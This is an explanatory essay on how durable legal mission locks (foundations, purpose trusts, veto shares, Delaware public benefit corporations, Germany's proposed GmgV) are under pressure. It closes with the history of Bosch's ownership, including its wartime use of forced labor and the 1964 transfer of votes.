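# How Durable Legal Mission Locks Are When Owners or Governments Push to Break Them

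## What a mission lock is and what it means to break one

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that holds a company to a stated purpose even after the people who own or run it want something else. Founders use mission locks because ordinary company law does little to protect a company's purpose. Whoever holds most of the votes picks the directors and, with enough votes, can rewrite the charter, including any commitment to public health or a free press. When a founder dies, sells out or brings in investors, some or all of that power passes to others along with the shares.

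Goodwill on the other side does not solve the problem, because people leave. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, the two sides agreed that a separate board would keep authority over the social mission. In an interview in the Purpose Foundation's *Steward Ownership*, co-founder Ben Cohen says the deal worked pretty well for 20 years. Then, he says, the managers who had made it left Unilever, and their successors thought it was a stupid deal and stopped honoring it. Scholars call the general process mission drift. *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures* (Cools and Bueken, 2025) traces it to insiders who get carried away by profit, new directors with other priorities, and new investors who want a higher return.

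A mission lock has to bind people who would rather not be bound, so a voluntary label does not help much. A company can earn a certification such as B Corp, which scores its social and environmental performance, but the next chief executive can let the certification lapse.

### The six parts of a lock

Every mission lock, whatever its legal form, has to settle six matters. If its documents leave one open, ordinary company or trust law decides it.

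The people who cast a company's votes elect its directors and decide whether to sell it. The Purpose Foundation, a German nonprofit that promotes alternative forms of ownership, uses a wider idea of control that also covers rights of approval and oversight and the right to decide who holds control next. Ownership can also bring money through dividends, the proceeds of a sale or winding-up, and gains on the shares. Anyone who has both the votes and a claim to this money has a standing reason to use the votes to get it.

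The third part is the stated purpose, which outsiders can compare with what the company does. A purpose such as "making excellent products" rules out almost nothing, so a company can hardly breach it. The fourth part is the amendment rule, which determines who can change the lock and by what vote or approval. All the other parts depend on this rule, because a strict clause about who votes gives little protection if a bare majority of shareholders can delete it.

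Guardians are the people who hold the lock's powers, such as trustees, foundation directors or members of an independent board. A lock should outlive any one of them, so it needs a way to replace them. Cools and Bueken point out that when a company's managers choose the directors of the foundation that controls the company, the company in effect controls itself, with neither shareholders nor the threat of a takeover to discipline it. The last part of a lock is the enforcer, a person or body with the legal right to go to court when someone breaches the lock. Without an enforcer, a breach has only the consequences that the guardians choose to impose.

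### Four common forms

Lawyers build most locks out of four legal forms, and none of the four settles all six matters unaided.

Foundations have the longest record as mission locks. A foundation is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no owners, and a foundation-owned company is one that a foundation controls. Denmark has about 1,400 foundations that own businesses, according to research that Manelli, Pek and colleagues cite in *Beyond Ownership As Usual*. Sometimes one foundation holds both the votes and the dividend rights, often with a separate board for each. In other cases two bodies split them, as at the German engineering group Bosch. The foundation's charter can contain both the purpose and the rules for choosing new directors. How hard the charter is to amend depends on its wording and on local foundation law. Enforcement is the main weakness, because a foundation has no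 owners or members with a personal reason to sue, and state supervision is the only outside check in the Purpose Foundation's comparison of the models.

In the United States, tax law makes it hard for foundations to own businesses, so founders more often use a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead, so someone else must be able to sue. Delaware's statute, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, lets the trust's creator name an enforcer and has the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoint one if nobody is serving. It also lets the creator give that enforcer the exclusive right to sue, which is risky if the enforcer is a friend of the trustees. The trust can hold all the votes in a company. Any money the trust receives must go to its purpose,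 but this rule does not cover dividends on shares the trust does not own.

The drafter still has to decide how to replace trustees and who may amend the trust. An act of the Delaware General Assembly allows the trust's terms to create a "protector" with power to remove and appoint trustees and, for certain ends, to amend the document. Many states base their trust law on the model Uniform Trust Code, which limits how long a purpose trust can run. The Pennsylvania Statutes' section *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* bars enforcement after 21 years. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes the model code's restrictions as a problem for founders who want to use a purpose trust for a business, and Oregon passed its own stewardship trust law in 2019. Delaware allows a purpose trust to last forever.

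A veto share, also called a golden share, has little or no economic value, but its holder can block listed decisions such as a sale or a change of purpose. Usually, people close to the company hold 99% of the votes, and an outside foundation holds the other 1% together with the veto. The Purpose Foundation does this for Ecosia, a search engine that spends its profits on planting trees. The form is cheap, and firms with revenue of up to about €20 million often choose it. It provides a strong part of the amendment rule and gives an outsider the power to resist changes. The company's articles must still settle who votes, who receives the money and who takes over next, since the veto only protects those clauses once they are written.

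A veto also lets its holder block decisions, such as a sale, but not order the company to act. It applies only to the decisions it lists. The Dutch chocolate company Tony's Chocolonely issued a golden share to a mission foundation it had set up. Cools and Bueken report criticism that this foundation cannot stop a sale of the company and that the other shareholders keep unlimited rights to the profits.

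The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is the loosest of the four. It is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over this balancing duty. The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Votes, dividends and the election of directors work as in any other company, and the PBC provisions add no hurdle to deleting the benefit from the charter.

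Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026. In that case, MPower Financing, a student loan company running short of cash, had accepted financing from two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched properly for a better offer. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty because it would contradict their duty to balance (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). It then dismissed the suit under a safe harbor in the statute, which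 protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

A PBC board has firm legal ground to reject the highest bid for the sake of its purpose, but the same safe harbor would very likely cover a board that considered the purpose and then accepted that bid. As Greco and Guarnera (2026) note in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, the plaintiffs complained only about the shareholders' financial interests. They did not argue that the board had neglected the public benefit, and it is still unknown how a court would rule on that claim.

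Companies can combine the forms. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia was already a benefit corporation, a close relative of the PBC, when its founder moved all the voting shares into a purpose trust.

### Steward-ownership

Much of the writing on mission locks uses the term steward-ownership, which the Purpose Foundation defines by two principles. Under self-determination, voting control stays with people connected to the company and its mission, who can neither sell that control nor leave it to their children. Under purpose orientation, profits serve the mission or go to charity. The people in control cannot take the profits, though they may draw a market salary, and outside investors may earn a limited return. Lawyers often call the second principle an "asset lock," a name that Sanders and Neitzel (2025), in *Steward Ownership*, consider misleading. A steward-owned company can buy and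 sell its assets freely, but it cannot pay the proceeds to the people who hold the votes.

Steward-ownership is much older than the term for it. A foundation has owned the German optics company Carl Zeiss since the late nineteenth century. The Purpose Foundation says it coined the term in 2015, the year it was founded, although another of its pages gives 2016. Cools and Bueken also credit the Purpose Foundation with launching the concept. Sanders and Neitzel extend the credit to several groups of German and Swiss entrepreneurs, who appear to have been the first to analyze these scattered structures as one idea.

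Steward-ownership sets rules for voting rights, profits and succession to control, but it leaves the company's purpose open. The Dutch bank Triodos points out that the watchmaker Rolex and the brewer Carlsberg are both steward-owned, and a reader may doubt that making luxury watches is a purpose that needs legal protection. Steward-ownership has no dedicated legal form in EU countries, though scholars have drafted one for Germany and outlined another for the Netherlands. Companies have to assemble it from foundations, trusts and special classes of shares.

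### Two ways to break a lock

Larkwell, an invented company, makes water filters. Its charter commits it to sell a basic filter to rural clinics at cost, and an independent foundation holds a share that lets it veto any change to that clause.

A formal break happens when someone repeals, amends or overrides the lock's text. For example, Larkwell might receive a generous takeover offer on condition that it removes the clause. The owners persuade the foundation to consent, and the shareholders vote to delete it. This break is easy to date because the company has to file its new charter. A formal break can be legal and even sensible, for instance if the clinics all have clean piped water by now.

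A break in practice happens when the lock's text stays the same but the company stops following it. Suppose Larkwell keeps the clause, but its managers begin to count a share of the head office's rent and advertising as part of "cost." The price of the basic filter doubles, and clinics wait eight months for delivery while full-price customers wait a week. The foundation's directors, two of whom got their seats because Larkwell's managers recommended them, read a favorable annual report and ask no questions. The veto doesn't apply because nobody has proposed a change.

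### Who pushes, and how to tell whether the lock held

Pressure on a lock comes from four sources. Investors or a parent company have the most obvious motive, and they do not always need votes. Cools and Bueken's main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Pressure from employees and from Microsoft, which held rights to profits but no votes, soon brought him back. A company that needs cash, as MPower did, finds it especially hard to refuse.

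The guardians themselves may want to get out of the lock or to benefit personally. They can vote themselves excessive fees or approve deals that move profits out of the foundation on poor terms. They can also grow too fond of the managers they are supposed to watch.

Every mission lock depends on law that courts and legislatures make and can change. Under the Delaware Code (2023), the Court of Chancery can modify or end a purpose trust unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. Delaware's legislature has amended its PBC provisions since 2013, including those on directors' duties and shareholder suits, and a founder cannot write a charter that prevents such amendments.

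A government can also act on a single company as its customer, regulator or part-owner, or by seizing it, as happened to the Zeiss works in eastern Germany after the Second World War.

We can compare such different cases by asking whether anyone changed the lock's text, whether control changed hands, and whether the company's conduct changed. Often one of these happens without the others. In the second Larkwell story, only the conduct changed. At MPower, the fight was over control, and the public benefit in the charter played little part.

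A clause may last for a century because nobody wanted to remove it, or because managers found it easier to ignore than to repeal, so its survival alone does not show that the lock worked. Better evidence comes from cases in which somebody with real power tried to break the lock and either failed or had to give something up to succeed.

Conduct is the hardest of the three to judge. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company controlled by a foundation, describes its mission as defeating serious chronic diseases. When it seemed to be losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs in 2025, the foundation's stewards removed part of the company's leadership, and the new chief executive wanted the company to "think more like Amazon." Triodos thinks competition led a steward-owned company to stray from its mission in this case. Others might say that selling more of a drug that treats obesity is the mission.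 The foundation kept control throughout, so the disagreement is only about conduct, and the stated purpose is too broad to settle it.

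## Who can change the lock, and by what vote

Novo Nordisk's foundation could back a new strategy without amending its charter. Owners whose plans plainly contradict a lock have to formally amend its text. Depending on the amendment rule, that may require the agreement of the shareholders, a state official, a judge, or an outside foundation that owns one share. An investor can buy shares to win a shareholder vote, but has to persuade an official, judge, or foundation.

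### Dropping the public benefit in Delaware

To amend the charter of a Delaware corporation, the directors first pass a resolution that sets out the new wording and declares it advisable. The shareholders then vote, and the change usually needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the amendment passes, the company files it with the state. Shareholders cannot start the process, which gives the board a veto. That veto is weak, though, because the majority that wants the amendment can usually elect directors who will propose it.

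Delaware law used to protect a PBC's public benefit more strongly. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a PBC could delete or change its public benefit only with the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock. It needed the same vote to merge into a company whose charter lacked the identical benefit. Without the merger rule, owners could have avoided the amendment vote by merging, since a merger can replace a charter without amending it.

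In July 2020 Delaware cut the vote for becoming a PBC, and for ceasing to be one, from two-thirds to a majority of the outstanding shares (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). In *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status*, the law firm Goodwin (2020) welcomed the reform as a help to companies that want to convert to a PBC. It did help them, but it also lowered the vote for leaving to the same level. If holders of 80% of the shares vote, two-thirds of all outstanding shares is about 83% of the votes cast, and a bare majority is about 63%. An investor with 51% of the shares can now pass either change alone, which was impossible before the reform.

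A company can restore the two-thirds requirement in its own charter. *Section 242*, as reproduced by LegalFix, provides that a charter clause requiring a larger vote can be changed only by that larger vote. A bare majority therefore cannot delete the two-thirds clause first and the public benefit afterward. The clause must also mention mergers, since the statute no longer covers them for PBCs. Companies that had relied on the statute alone lost their two-thirds rule in 2020 without a shareholder vote.

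To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. This test is far easier to meet at a large listed company. At a listed company worth $10 billion, $2 million buys 0.02% of the shares, which many investors could afford. At a private company of the same value, plaintiffs need $200 million worth between them on the day they file.

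The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, but the current Code applies the test to every kind of suit over the balancing duty. Employees with a few shares and outside foundations that hold only a veto share rarely meet it.

Directors may pay little even if a suit against them succeeds. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the directors had no conflict of interest, so the company can shield them from paying damages. Outsiders may never learn of the failure, because a PBC has to report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its shareholders.

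### Why a high threshold can fail

The fictional water filter maker Larkwell can illustrate how much protection a voting threshold gives. Leaving aside its veto share for now, suppose the company has 100 votes. The founders hold 20, the employees 10 and the investors 70. The investors want to delete the clause about selling filters to clinics at cost.

If the charter requires a simple majority or two-thirds, the investors can pass the change alone. If it requires 85%, the founders can block the change, because the investors and employees together have only 80%. The employees cannot block it by themselves, because the investors and founders together have 90%.

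Now Larkwell needs money and sells 100 new votes to the investors. The founders and employees keep all their votes, but the founders' 20 are now 10% of the total and the employees' 10 are 5%. The investors hold 170 of 200 votes, exactly 85%, and can delete the clause on their own.

The founders lose the power to block a change on their own long before the sale is complete. They need more than 15% of the votes to block one, and the 34th new vote leaves them with 20 of 134, just under that. From then on they need the employees to vote with them, and after the hundredth new vote even the two groups together cannot block a change.

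The table gives each coalition's share of the votes before and after the sale. The last column shows the outcome if the charter also requires the consent of an outside foundation with a veto share and the foundation refuses.

| Voting for the change | Before the sale | After the sale | Reaches 85%? | Result if the foundation refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 70% | 85% | Only after the sale | Fails |
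| Investors and employees | 80% | 90% | Only after the sale | Fails |
| Investors and founders | 90% | 95% | Before and after | Fails |
| Founders and employees | 30% | 15% | No | Fails |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | Before and after | Fails |

The new shares do not need the founders' approval. Directors, whom the investors elect, can normally issue any shares that the charter already authorizes. If too few are left, the company has to amend the charter to authorize more, but Delaware lowered the vote required for that in 2023, according to a Delaware court opinion about the cannabis company Tilray. Founders can protect themselves by requiring an 85% vote to issue new voting shares too, or by giving their class a fixed percentage of the votes however many shares exist. A right to buy a proportional part of any new shares is less useful, because founders who need outside money can seldom afford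 to use it. New shares can also change who is able to meet the shareholder thresholds that protect Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the purpose trust that elects a majority of the company's board.

Selling more shares does not weaken the foundation's veto, because the veto does not depend on the percentage of shares the foundation holds. Delaware law also makes it hard for other shareholders to vote a veto away. Chief Justice Seitz of the Delaware Supreme Court explains that a class of shares gets its own vote on certain amendments that would alter its powers, preferences or special rights. If the veto belongs to a class with only one share, the holder of that share should be able to block such an amendment.

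### What a veto share covers

According to Cools and Bueken, the veto usually covers a sale, a change of purpose, dissolution of the company and anything else that contradicts the principles of steward-ownership. Ecosia's articles allow the founder and co-owner to sell their voting shares only to the company's employees or managers, and allow the Purpose Foundation to veto amendments that contradict steward-ownership. An outside buyer therefore cannot acquire control under the current articles, and the founders cannot remove the transfer limit without the foundation's consent.

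A veto over amendments gives the foundation no reason to look at budgets, hiring or prices. The veto holder at the British coffee company Cafédirect has a wider role. According to Purpose's *Status of Steward-Ownership Worldwide*, a separate company set up in 2003 or 2004 holds a "guardian share" and supervises both changes to Cafédirect's sustainability standard and whether Cafédirect meets it. This gives the guardian at least some chance of noticing if Cafédirect breaks the standard in practice.

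National law limits what a company's articles can say. Purpose reports that Austrian law did not let companies separate voting rights from dividend rights, and that the workaround its advisers had found was untested. Spain's Supreme Court held in January 2023 that a company cannot deny its shareholders a share of the profits indefinitely. Even if a foundation's veto is valid, a court may refuse to enforce the clause it protects.

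Insolvency is a bigger gap, because a veto share restrains the company and its shareholders, who lose most of their say once the company cannot pay its debts. In German proceedings, an administrator normally takes over managing and selling the assets on behalf of the creditors. In the United States, a bankruptcy court can approve the sale of a whole business without a shareholder vote. The buyer can take the brand, factory and patents, while the purpose clause, veto share and unpaid debts stay with the old company.

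Suppose a lender offers Larkwell a rescue loan on condition that the clinics clause is removed. The foundation can refuse, but if Larkwell then fails, the clinics lose their cheap filters anyway. Some founders write an exception for this situation. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's charter, for example, bars any sale of the companies' shares unless a company's survival is at stake. Such an exception is sensible, but it gives anyone who wants a sale a reason to present the company's finances as desperate.

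### Foundations and their supervisors

A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can buy the votes to change its charter. In Germany, the foundation's board, or another body named in the charter, decides on a change, and the state authority must approve it. The conditions have been the same nationwide since July 2023, when a reform of the Civil Code took effect. The government's bill to the Bundestag aimed to settle the private law of foundations conclusively in that code.

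The code sets a stricter test the more deeply a change affects the foundation:

- A minor change only has to make it easier to fulfill the purpose.
- A change to a defining feature, such as the foundation's seat or the way it pursues its purpose, requires that circumstances have altered substantially since the founding and that the change is necessary to adapt to them. The same test applies to a modest change of the purpose itself.
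- Replacing the purpose, or narrowing it considerably, is possible only if the foundation can no longer fulfill it on a lasting basis or if the purpose endangers the common good.

The board must respect the founder's will in any change, according to the official guidance on the FIM-Portal. Founders can make these tests stricter or looser, but only when they set up the foundation, so a later board cannot loosen them itself. A looser rule must specify what the board may change.

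The grounds for replacing a foundation's purpose are close to the old ones. Under the earlier text of the code, reproduced by the Regierungspräsidium Gießen (2021), the authority itself could set a new purpose when the old one had become impossible to fulfil or endangered the common good. The foundation now normally acts first. The authority can still change the charter if the change is necessary and the foundation does not act in time, according to the town of Gerlingen (2025).

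These rules are a serious obstacle to breaking a lock. Larkwell's investors would have to show a public official that selling filters at cost had become unworkable, and the prospect of higher profit without the clause would not be enough. The supervision is limited, however. Under a bill before the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, the authority monitors whether a foundation's administration is lawful. An open breach of the charter would be unlawful, but the authority would have little reason to object to a timid or lazy board that stays within a vague purpose. The rules also apply only to foundations in the legal sense. The charitable body that owns most of Bosch calls itself a *Stiftung*, the German word for foundation, but it is a limited liability company, so the Civil Code's test for a change of purpose does not protect it.

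Denmark has a separate statute for foundations that run or control businesses, and one national agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them. The agency must approve changes to the charter and can remove directors. The board also needs the agency's consent for extraordinary transactions that could endanger the fulfillment of the charter. This consent requirement matters when a charter doesn't mention selling the company, because the board could then sell without an amendment, and a supervisor who only approves amendments might not learn of the sale in advance.

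### Trusts and the courts

With trusts, the outside body is usually a court. A court-approved change to a trust's terms is called a variation. In an ordinary private trust, the beneficiaries can often agree on a change, and the court consents on behalf of children and people not yet born. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could agree, so any change has to come from a person the trust document empowers, such as a protector, or from a court with power under the statute. A founder who excludes the court's power, as Delaware permits, and names no protector may leave nobody able to correct a mistake.

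Under a doctrine called cy-près, a court can redirect a charitable trust's property to a purpose close to the original one if the original becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable. In the United States, the state's attorney general represents the public in such cases.

An American case that lawyers often cite began with the will of Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who left money to turn public opinion against slavery. Before the courts had settled the will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. In 1867 the highest court of Massachusetts directed the money to helping former slaves, rather than giving it to Jackson's relatives or letting the trustees spend it as they liked.

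Cy-près applies only when a trust's purpose has failed, so it is little help to anyone who merely finds the purpose inconvenient. Founders cannot count on it for a company, though, because the traditional doctrine covers only charitable trusts, and most purpose trusts that hold voting shares are not charitable.

### A lock that no vote can lift

Germany's government plans a legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV, or company with locked assets), in which neither shareholders nor guardians could remove the central clause. Academics published drafts in 2020, 2021 and 2024, and the governing parties promised the form in their 2025 coalition agreement. On March 4, 2026, the justice ministry published an outline agreed with the finance ministry. Verfassungsblog's *Konzept und Rahmen* (2026) describes it as the first political outline after more than six years of debate.

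The BMJV's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026) proposes a company form, the GmgV, with an asset lock that no amendment could lift. The company would have to keep its profits and could never pay out its assets. Members could not sell their membership or leave it to their children, and on leaving they would get back at most what they had put in. The company could not convert into another German legal form. EU law restricts limits on moving abroad, so the ministries hope to allow conversion only into foreign forms with a comparable lock. The associations that audit cooperatives would check compliance every one or two years, depending on the company's size. If the company were wound up, whatever remained after paying creditors and departing members would go to another GmgV or to the treasury.

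The proposal locks up the money but leaves the purpose mostly open, so a GmgV that makes water filters could switch to making pumps. The ministries are considering whether to let founders add further permanent clauses, for example on the line of business or on selling the company.

Supporters expect the proposed form to help with succession, since an owner without heirs could pass the firm to capable people who could not afford to buy it. A motion in the Deutscher Bundestag calls for a bill as soon as possible, on the grounds that a wider choice of legal forms strengthens competition and innovation. The Deutscher Notarverein, the notaries' association, also welcomes the plan in its *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

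Much of organized business is unconvinced that a separate form is needed. DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, reports that only two of its 79 chambers, along with some companies and their associations, see a need for one. The auditors' institute, IDW (2026), supports the aim but does not think it requires a new form. This objection is stronger for large firms than for small ones, because existing German foundation structures are expensive, according to Purpose, and the cheaper veto share requires finding a foundation to hold it.

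Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a free-market think tank, calls the GmgV a "romantic nightmare" and predicts bad incentives, tax avoidance and rigidity. The ministries have tried to address the tax objection by proposing no special tax privileges and a periodic charge in place of the inheritance tax that a company without heirs would otherwise escape.

The German Bar Association's concern about finance is harder to answer. In *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), the association warns that the new form would make funding more difficult, lead to poor use of capital and keep companies from the owners best able to run them. The outline bans payments that depend on profits, including profit-participating loans, but Triodos describes such loans as one of the main ways young steward-owned companies now raise money. A start-up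 that needs risk capital might therefore have to stay with a veto share even after the new form exists.

By December 2026 the plan had made little visible progress. A press release of November 3, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still refers to the GmgV as planned. By contrast, the same sentence of the coalition agreement promised a reform of cooperative law, and *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that a bill for it was before parliament in October.

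### The case against rigid locks

The Bar Association also warns of the dangers of a permanent guarantee. Founders cannot foresee what their purpose will mean in fifty years. A clause can become useless, as Larkwell's would once the clinics had piped water, or even harmful. Researchers might find that the filter's resin releases something toxic while the charter still commits the company to selling it. Managers who cannot change such a clause will probably start to ignore it, and doing so with good reason may make it easier to ignore others.

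The GmgV largely avoids this problem, because a rule against paying out profits does not become obsolete the way a product does. The problem would return if founders could also make the line of business permanent.

Defenders of locks reply that the text can stay open to change as long as someone outside the company must approve any change. Investors cannot outvote the outside approver, who should gain nothing from agreeing. The German rules and cy-près both work this way, and Jackson's bequest shows that a court can update a purpose without giving the money to the people who want it.

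Requiring outside approval to change a mission lock works well when the purpose has failed in a way that outsiders can check. It works less well when the company's own managers supply the evidence, because an official or judge who sees only their figures can easily approve the wrong change. Private veto holders are a further problem because, unlike a German authority, they usually have no statutory test to apply and can consent for any reason their own charter permits. At Tony's Chocolonely, the supervisory board picked the first members of the mission foundation's board, who now choose their successors.

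A founder can narrow the veto holder's discretion by writing the conditions for consent into the terms of the veto share. For example, the terms might let Larkwell's foundation release the company from the clinics clause only if independent measurements show that the clinics have safe water or that the filter does harm. A takeover bid, however generous, would then not be a valid reason to consent.

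## Separating votes from profits and choosing successors: Bosch and Patagonia

A veto share leaves the votes with people who may also profit from using them. Bosch and Patagonia went further by moving all or most of the votes to a body with almost no claim on the profits. At each company, a separate body collects most of the profits but cannot vote.

A hypothetical company, Larkwell, shows why a founder might want to separate votes from profits. Suppose its founders give a charity 99.99% of the capital in non-voting shares. A small group of trustees gets the remaining 0.01%, which carries all the votes, but the trustees may not keep any of the money for themselves. A competitor then offers €100 million for the company. The charity would receive all but €10,000 of the price, but it cannot vote on the sale. The trustees can accept the offer, but they would gain nothing from it unless the buyer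 promised them a job or a fee on the side. They would also gain nothing from voting for a large dividend.

This arrangement weakens the check on bad management. Shareholders who lose money when managers waste it have a reason to complain and the votes to act. At Larkwell, the charity would lose the money but the trustees would hold the votes, so lazy management could go on for years.

The founders must also decide who takes over when a trustee dies or retires. They usually let the remaining trustees choose, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. Such a group can keep its outlook for a long time, but if it goes wrong, nobody outside can replace it.

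### Robert Bosch's will

Robert Bosch opened a workshop in Stuttgart in 1886 and built it into a worldwide business with ignition devices for engines. He lost two intended successors, according to Bähr and Erker's *History of a Global Enterprise*, an independent study based on the company's archives. The manager he regarded as his crown prince died in a plane crash in 1917, and his son died in 1921 after years of multiple sclerosis. A second son was born in 1928, when Bosch was well into his sixties.

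Robert Bosch first tried to share ownership with his directors by turning the company into a stock corporation in 1917 and selling them shares. According to Bosch (2012), a biographical brochure from the company and its foundation, this did not work in the long run. He bought the shares back, and in 1937 he made the company a GmbH, a private limited company whose shares do not trade on an exchange. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charitable foundation that now owns most of the company, says he made this change to keep out outside influence.

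In 1938 Robert Bosch drew up a will with guidelines for his successors. The company was to remain "financially independent, autonomous, and able to take appropriate action" for as many generations as possible. He also wanted his descendants to keep a lasting tie to it, and part of the profits to go to charity.

He left the choice of how to achieve all this to seven executors who knew him and his views. They had 30 years to carry out his wishes, according to IGM's *Archive of the Robert Bosch Foundation*, a page from the foundation's institute for the history of medicine. Stewards.gr's *Bosch* reports that the executors were to choose one of three ownership structures outlined in the will. They elected as chairman Hans Walz, who had joined the company in 1912 as Bosch's private secretary and had risen to run it, so the head of the company also led the group that would decide who controlled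 it.

### Private control in the Nazi state

Bosch faced its first severe test before anyone had separated the votes from the profits. Robert Bosch controlled the company until he died in March 1942, and then his executors did. No outside shareholder had any power over it.

Bosch was a liberal who despised the Nazis, and he was repelled by Hitler when they met in September 1933. Walz and two other members of the board of management joined the Nazi party, which the brochure says they did to relieve the pressure on the company. In 1937 Bosch hired Carl Goerdeler, a former mayor of Leipzig, as an adviser. Goerdeler became the civilian leader of the resistance and would have been chancellor if the attempt to kill Hitler on July 20, 1944, had succeeded.

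Goerdeler's contract with Bosch gave him cover. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Robert Bosch* describes how he and his friends used sham business trips to tell people abroad about the opposition's aims. Another Bosch adviser, Albrecht Fischer, knew of the coup plans and volunteered to serve as political commissioner in the Stuttgart military district. The company also hired people the regime persecuted and gave money to help Jews emigrate. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, later honored Walz as Righteous Among the Nations.

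Bosch also armed the Nazi regime. It developed gasoline injection for aircraft engines on the state's orders and, as its *Cars and beyond 1926–1945* acknowledges, used forced laborers, some of whom lived and worked in inhumane conditions. Two of its plants were hidden armaments factories. The Trillke plant, in a forest near Hildesheim, supplied the starters and other electrical parts for every new German tank from October 1943, according to Porta Polonica, a website on the history of Poles in Germany.

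About 3,100 forced laborers worked at the Hildesheim plant during the war, at times making up around half of the workforce. Porta Polonica's *Forced labour in a hidden factory near Hildesheim* describes shifts of ten to twelve hours, barracks without running water, and rations so poor that, by the plant management's own account, Ukrainian workers fell unconscious at the machines nearly every day. The other hidden factory, Dreilinden Maschinenbau near Berlin, exploited about 2,900 forced laborers. Some 800 of them were women from concentration camps, most of them very young Poles, according to a summary of the book *Ich sah den Namen Bosch*.

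The plant's directors asked for these workers, so orders from above were not the only cause. Porta Polonica documents their requests to the local employment office, the labor ministry, the army high command and the armaments ministry. The first group, 59 French prisoners of war, arrived in 1940, and using them in an arms factory plainly violated the Geneva Convention.

Historians weigh the two sides of this record differently. Scholtyseck, in *Robert Bosch und der 20. Juli 1944*, treats the circle around the founder as a liberal resistance network that historians had largely neglected. Bähr and Erker say they stress Bosch's ambivalence more than Scholtyseck did, and see a balancing act between compliance and opposition. Bähr (2020), in *Between values orientation and economic logic*, considers the founder's principles irreconcilable with Nazi ideology and describes managers caught between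 those principles and the company's business interests.

Nobody changed the text of Robert Bosch's will, and the company stayed in private hands, yet it still served the war effort. Private control made some difference, since a board that answered to outside shareholders, some of them loyal to the party, could hardly have kept Goerdeler on the payroll. Private control did much less for the people on the assembly lines, partly because the state decided what the factories made and partly because the managers wanted the labor.

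The will may even have encouraged the executors to comply. Bosch told them to secure the company's existence and its "strong and meaningful development," and added that "no sacrifice may be considered too great." He was surely not thinking of anything like Hildesheim, but an executor who put the company's survival above everything else would have found it hard to justify a refusal that might have ended its independence. Refusing would probably not have stopped the production either. The regime had shown that it could replace an unwilling owner in 1933, when it forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers out of his business.

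### What the Allies changed

After the war, Bosch faced the Allies' campaign against concentrated industrial power. Bähr and Erker date its "deconcentration case" to 1947 to 1952. According to Porta Polonica, the Allies required Bosch to give up its plants outside Stuttgart, and the case ended with a settlement early in 1952. The company refused for decades to compensate former forced laborers.

The Allied case concerned the company's size and left it with the founder's estate, whose executors went on running it. Their main opponents over the next decade were members of the founder's family.

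### The transfer of 1964

Bähr and Erker describe years of disputes between the executors and the family's shareholders over what the will meant. One issue was whether the founder's son Robert, by then an adult, should join the board of management. The executors reached a solution 22 years after the founder's death, well within their 30 years.

On June 26, 1964, Robert Bosch's heirs and executors signed a contract to sell and transfer the company's shares (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2014). The buyer was a charitable company that Bosch had founded in 1921 to manage his holdings, and which took the name Robert Bosch Stiftung in 1969. It acquired most of the company's capital but gave up the attached votes, which went to a newly created company that later became Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. A few days after the signing, notices in all Bosch plants announced that the company's profits would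 from then on mainly serve the general public.

*Industrietreuhand* means industrial trust, but it is a limited partnership whose partners hold stakes in it, not a trust in the American sense. The table shows who owns what, according to Bosch (2024) and, for the family's tiny stake, the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020). Bosch (2026), a company profile, gives the same main figures.

| Holder | Share of the capital | Share of the votes |
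|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity | about 94% | none |
| ERBO II, a charity founded by the family | about 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH itself | about 1% | none |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | 0.01% | about 93% |
| Bosch family | 0.001% | about 7% |

The trust's share of the votes is about 9,300 times its share of the capital. If Bosch paid a €200 million dividend, the trust would receive about €20,000.

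The family applied the same principle to its own shares in December 2020. It gave nearly all of its roughly 7.4% of the capital to two charitable bodies and kept a 0.001% stake that still carries about 7% of the votes.

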